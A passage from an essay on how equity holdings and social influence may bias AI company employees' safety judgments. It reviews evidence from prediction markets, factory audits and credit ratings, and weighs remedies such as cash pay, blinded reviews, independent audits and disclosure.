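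The Google study provides evidence that colleagues tend to form similar judgments. An employee was 12 to 20 percent more likely to bet on an outcome if a colleague sitting ten feet away had already done so. Employees changed desks about every 90 days, which let Cowgill and coauthors check whether Google had seated like-minded people together. Bets resembled those of current and recent neighbours but not future ones, so sitting together probably caused the agreement. The neighbours may have shared good information as well as mistakes.

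*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about Anthropic employees' donations. It predicts that shared information, friends, advisers and financial interests will make these donations converge enough to affect which causes get funded. It also gives the counterargument that Anthropic employs thousands of people with diverse views, some of whom criticise the company internally. The essay says its prediction needs testing.

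As with employees' share purchases, ratings could still rank companies correctly if the bias were the same at every company. A sudden fall in one company's ratings would also be informative, unless its most critical employees had just arrived or its share price had just dropped.

### Remedies that AI companies could use

Carlsmith discusses paying safety staff in cash instead of equity, while keeping their total pay comparable to other employees'. Paying them less could drive away good researchers who care about money as well as safety. Cash would remove the direct link between a safety judgment and an employee's wealth. Cole and colleagues' experiment with loan officers gives some reason to think this would help. But cash pay would leave the role effect in place, and a salary can also give employees a reason not to upset the company.

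Employees know they own shares, but companies can keep them from knowing what depends on a particular judgment. Reviewers could grade test results without knowing which company made the model or whether a release depended on their grades. Managers could define failure in writing before anyone saw the results. Both measures would make it harder to adjust the standard to suit the outcome. They would not help much when employees recognise their company's model, or with questions about the company's conduct as a whole.

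Companies could also require reviewers to list the strongest reasons against a release before giving their opinion, which takes little effort. A similar exercise failed with practising lawyers, but in the motorcycle case it helped with predictions, though not with judgments of fairness. It is therefore more promising for questions such as "Will users bypass this safeguard within a month?" than for "Are we being responsible?"

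Forecasting markets would reward employees for accuracy and let them disagree without confronting a manager. Google's experience suggests that these markets could produce useful forecasts and become less biased over time. But Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a mixed record at Google and many other companies. The markets would also be less useful for forecasting the worst risks, because nobody expects to collect winnings after a catastrophe.

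The best-tested remedy is to change who chooses, pays and checks the judge. Before the Gujarat trial, the state already had strict rules for auditors. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. False reports were still common, and fell sharply only under the trial's new system. The independent audits in Amodei's proposal would therefore probably do more good if a regulator assigned the auditors and repeated a random sample of their tests.

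Some of this separation is possible inside a company. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one credit rating agency, in which a surveillance team judged securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. The gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The teams were not randomly assigned, so differences in skill or information may explain part of the result. An AI company could similarly have a team with no product responsibilities repeat some safety assessments and report any disagreement to the board.

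### Announcing "I hold equity"

Disclosure alone would probably help very little. Most people who follow AI companies already assume that employees own shares, so they learn almost nothing new from "I hold equity." They would learn more from how large the holding is relative to the employee's wealth, when the employee can sell it, and whether the employee's stated opinion would help or hurt its value.

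Even a detailed disclosure could backfire, as disclosure did in the coin-jar and house-price experiments, if it led employees to defend the company more strongly. Disclosure worked better when advisers could refuse the conflict of interest, and AI companies could give employees that choice by letting them take cash instead of shares. But employees would have to give up far more than those advisers did, and Carlsmith writes that he does not casually turn down the amount of money at stake for him.

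Disclosure may be more useful inside a company than outside it. Someone discussing Carlsmith's post suggested that colleagues might find a warning more persuasive from a person who would lose money along with them if the company acted on it. The same commenter thought people speaking to the public should avoid the conflict of interest altogether, because outsiders struggle to tell what is in the company's interest.
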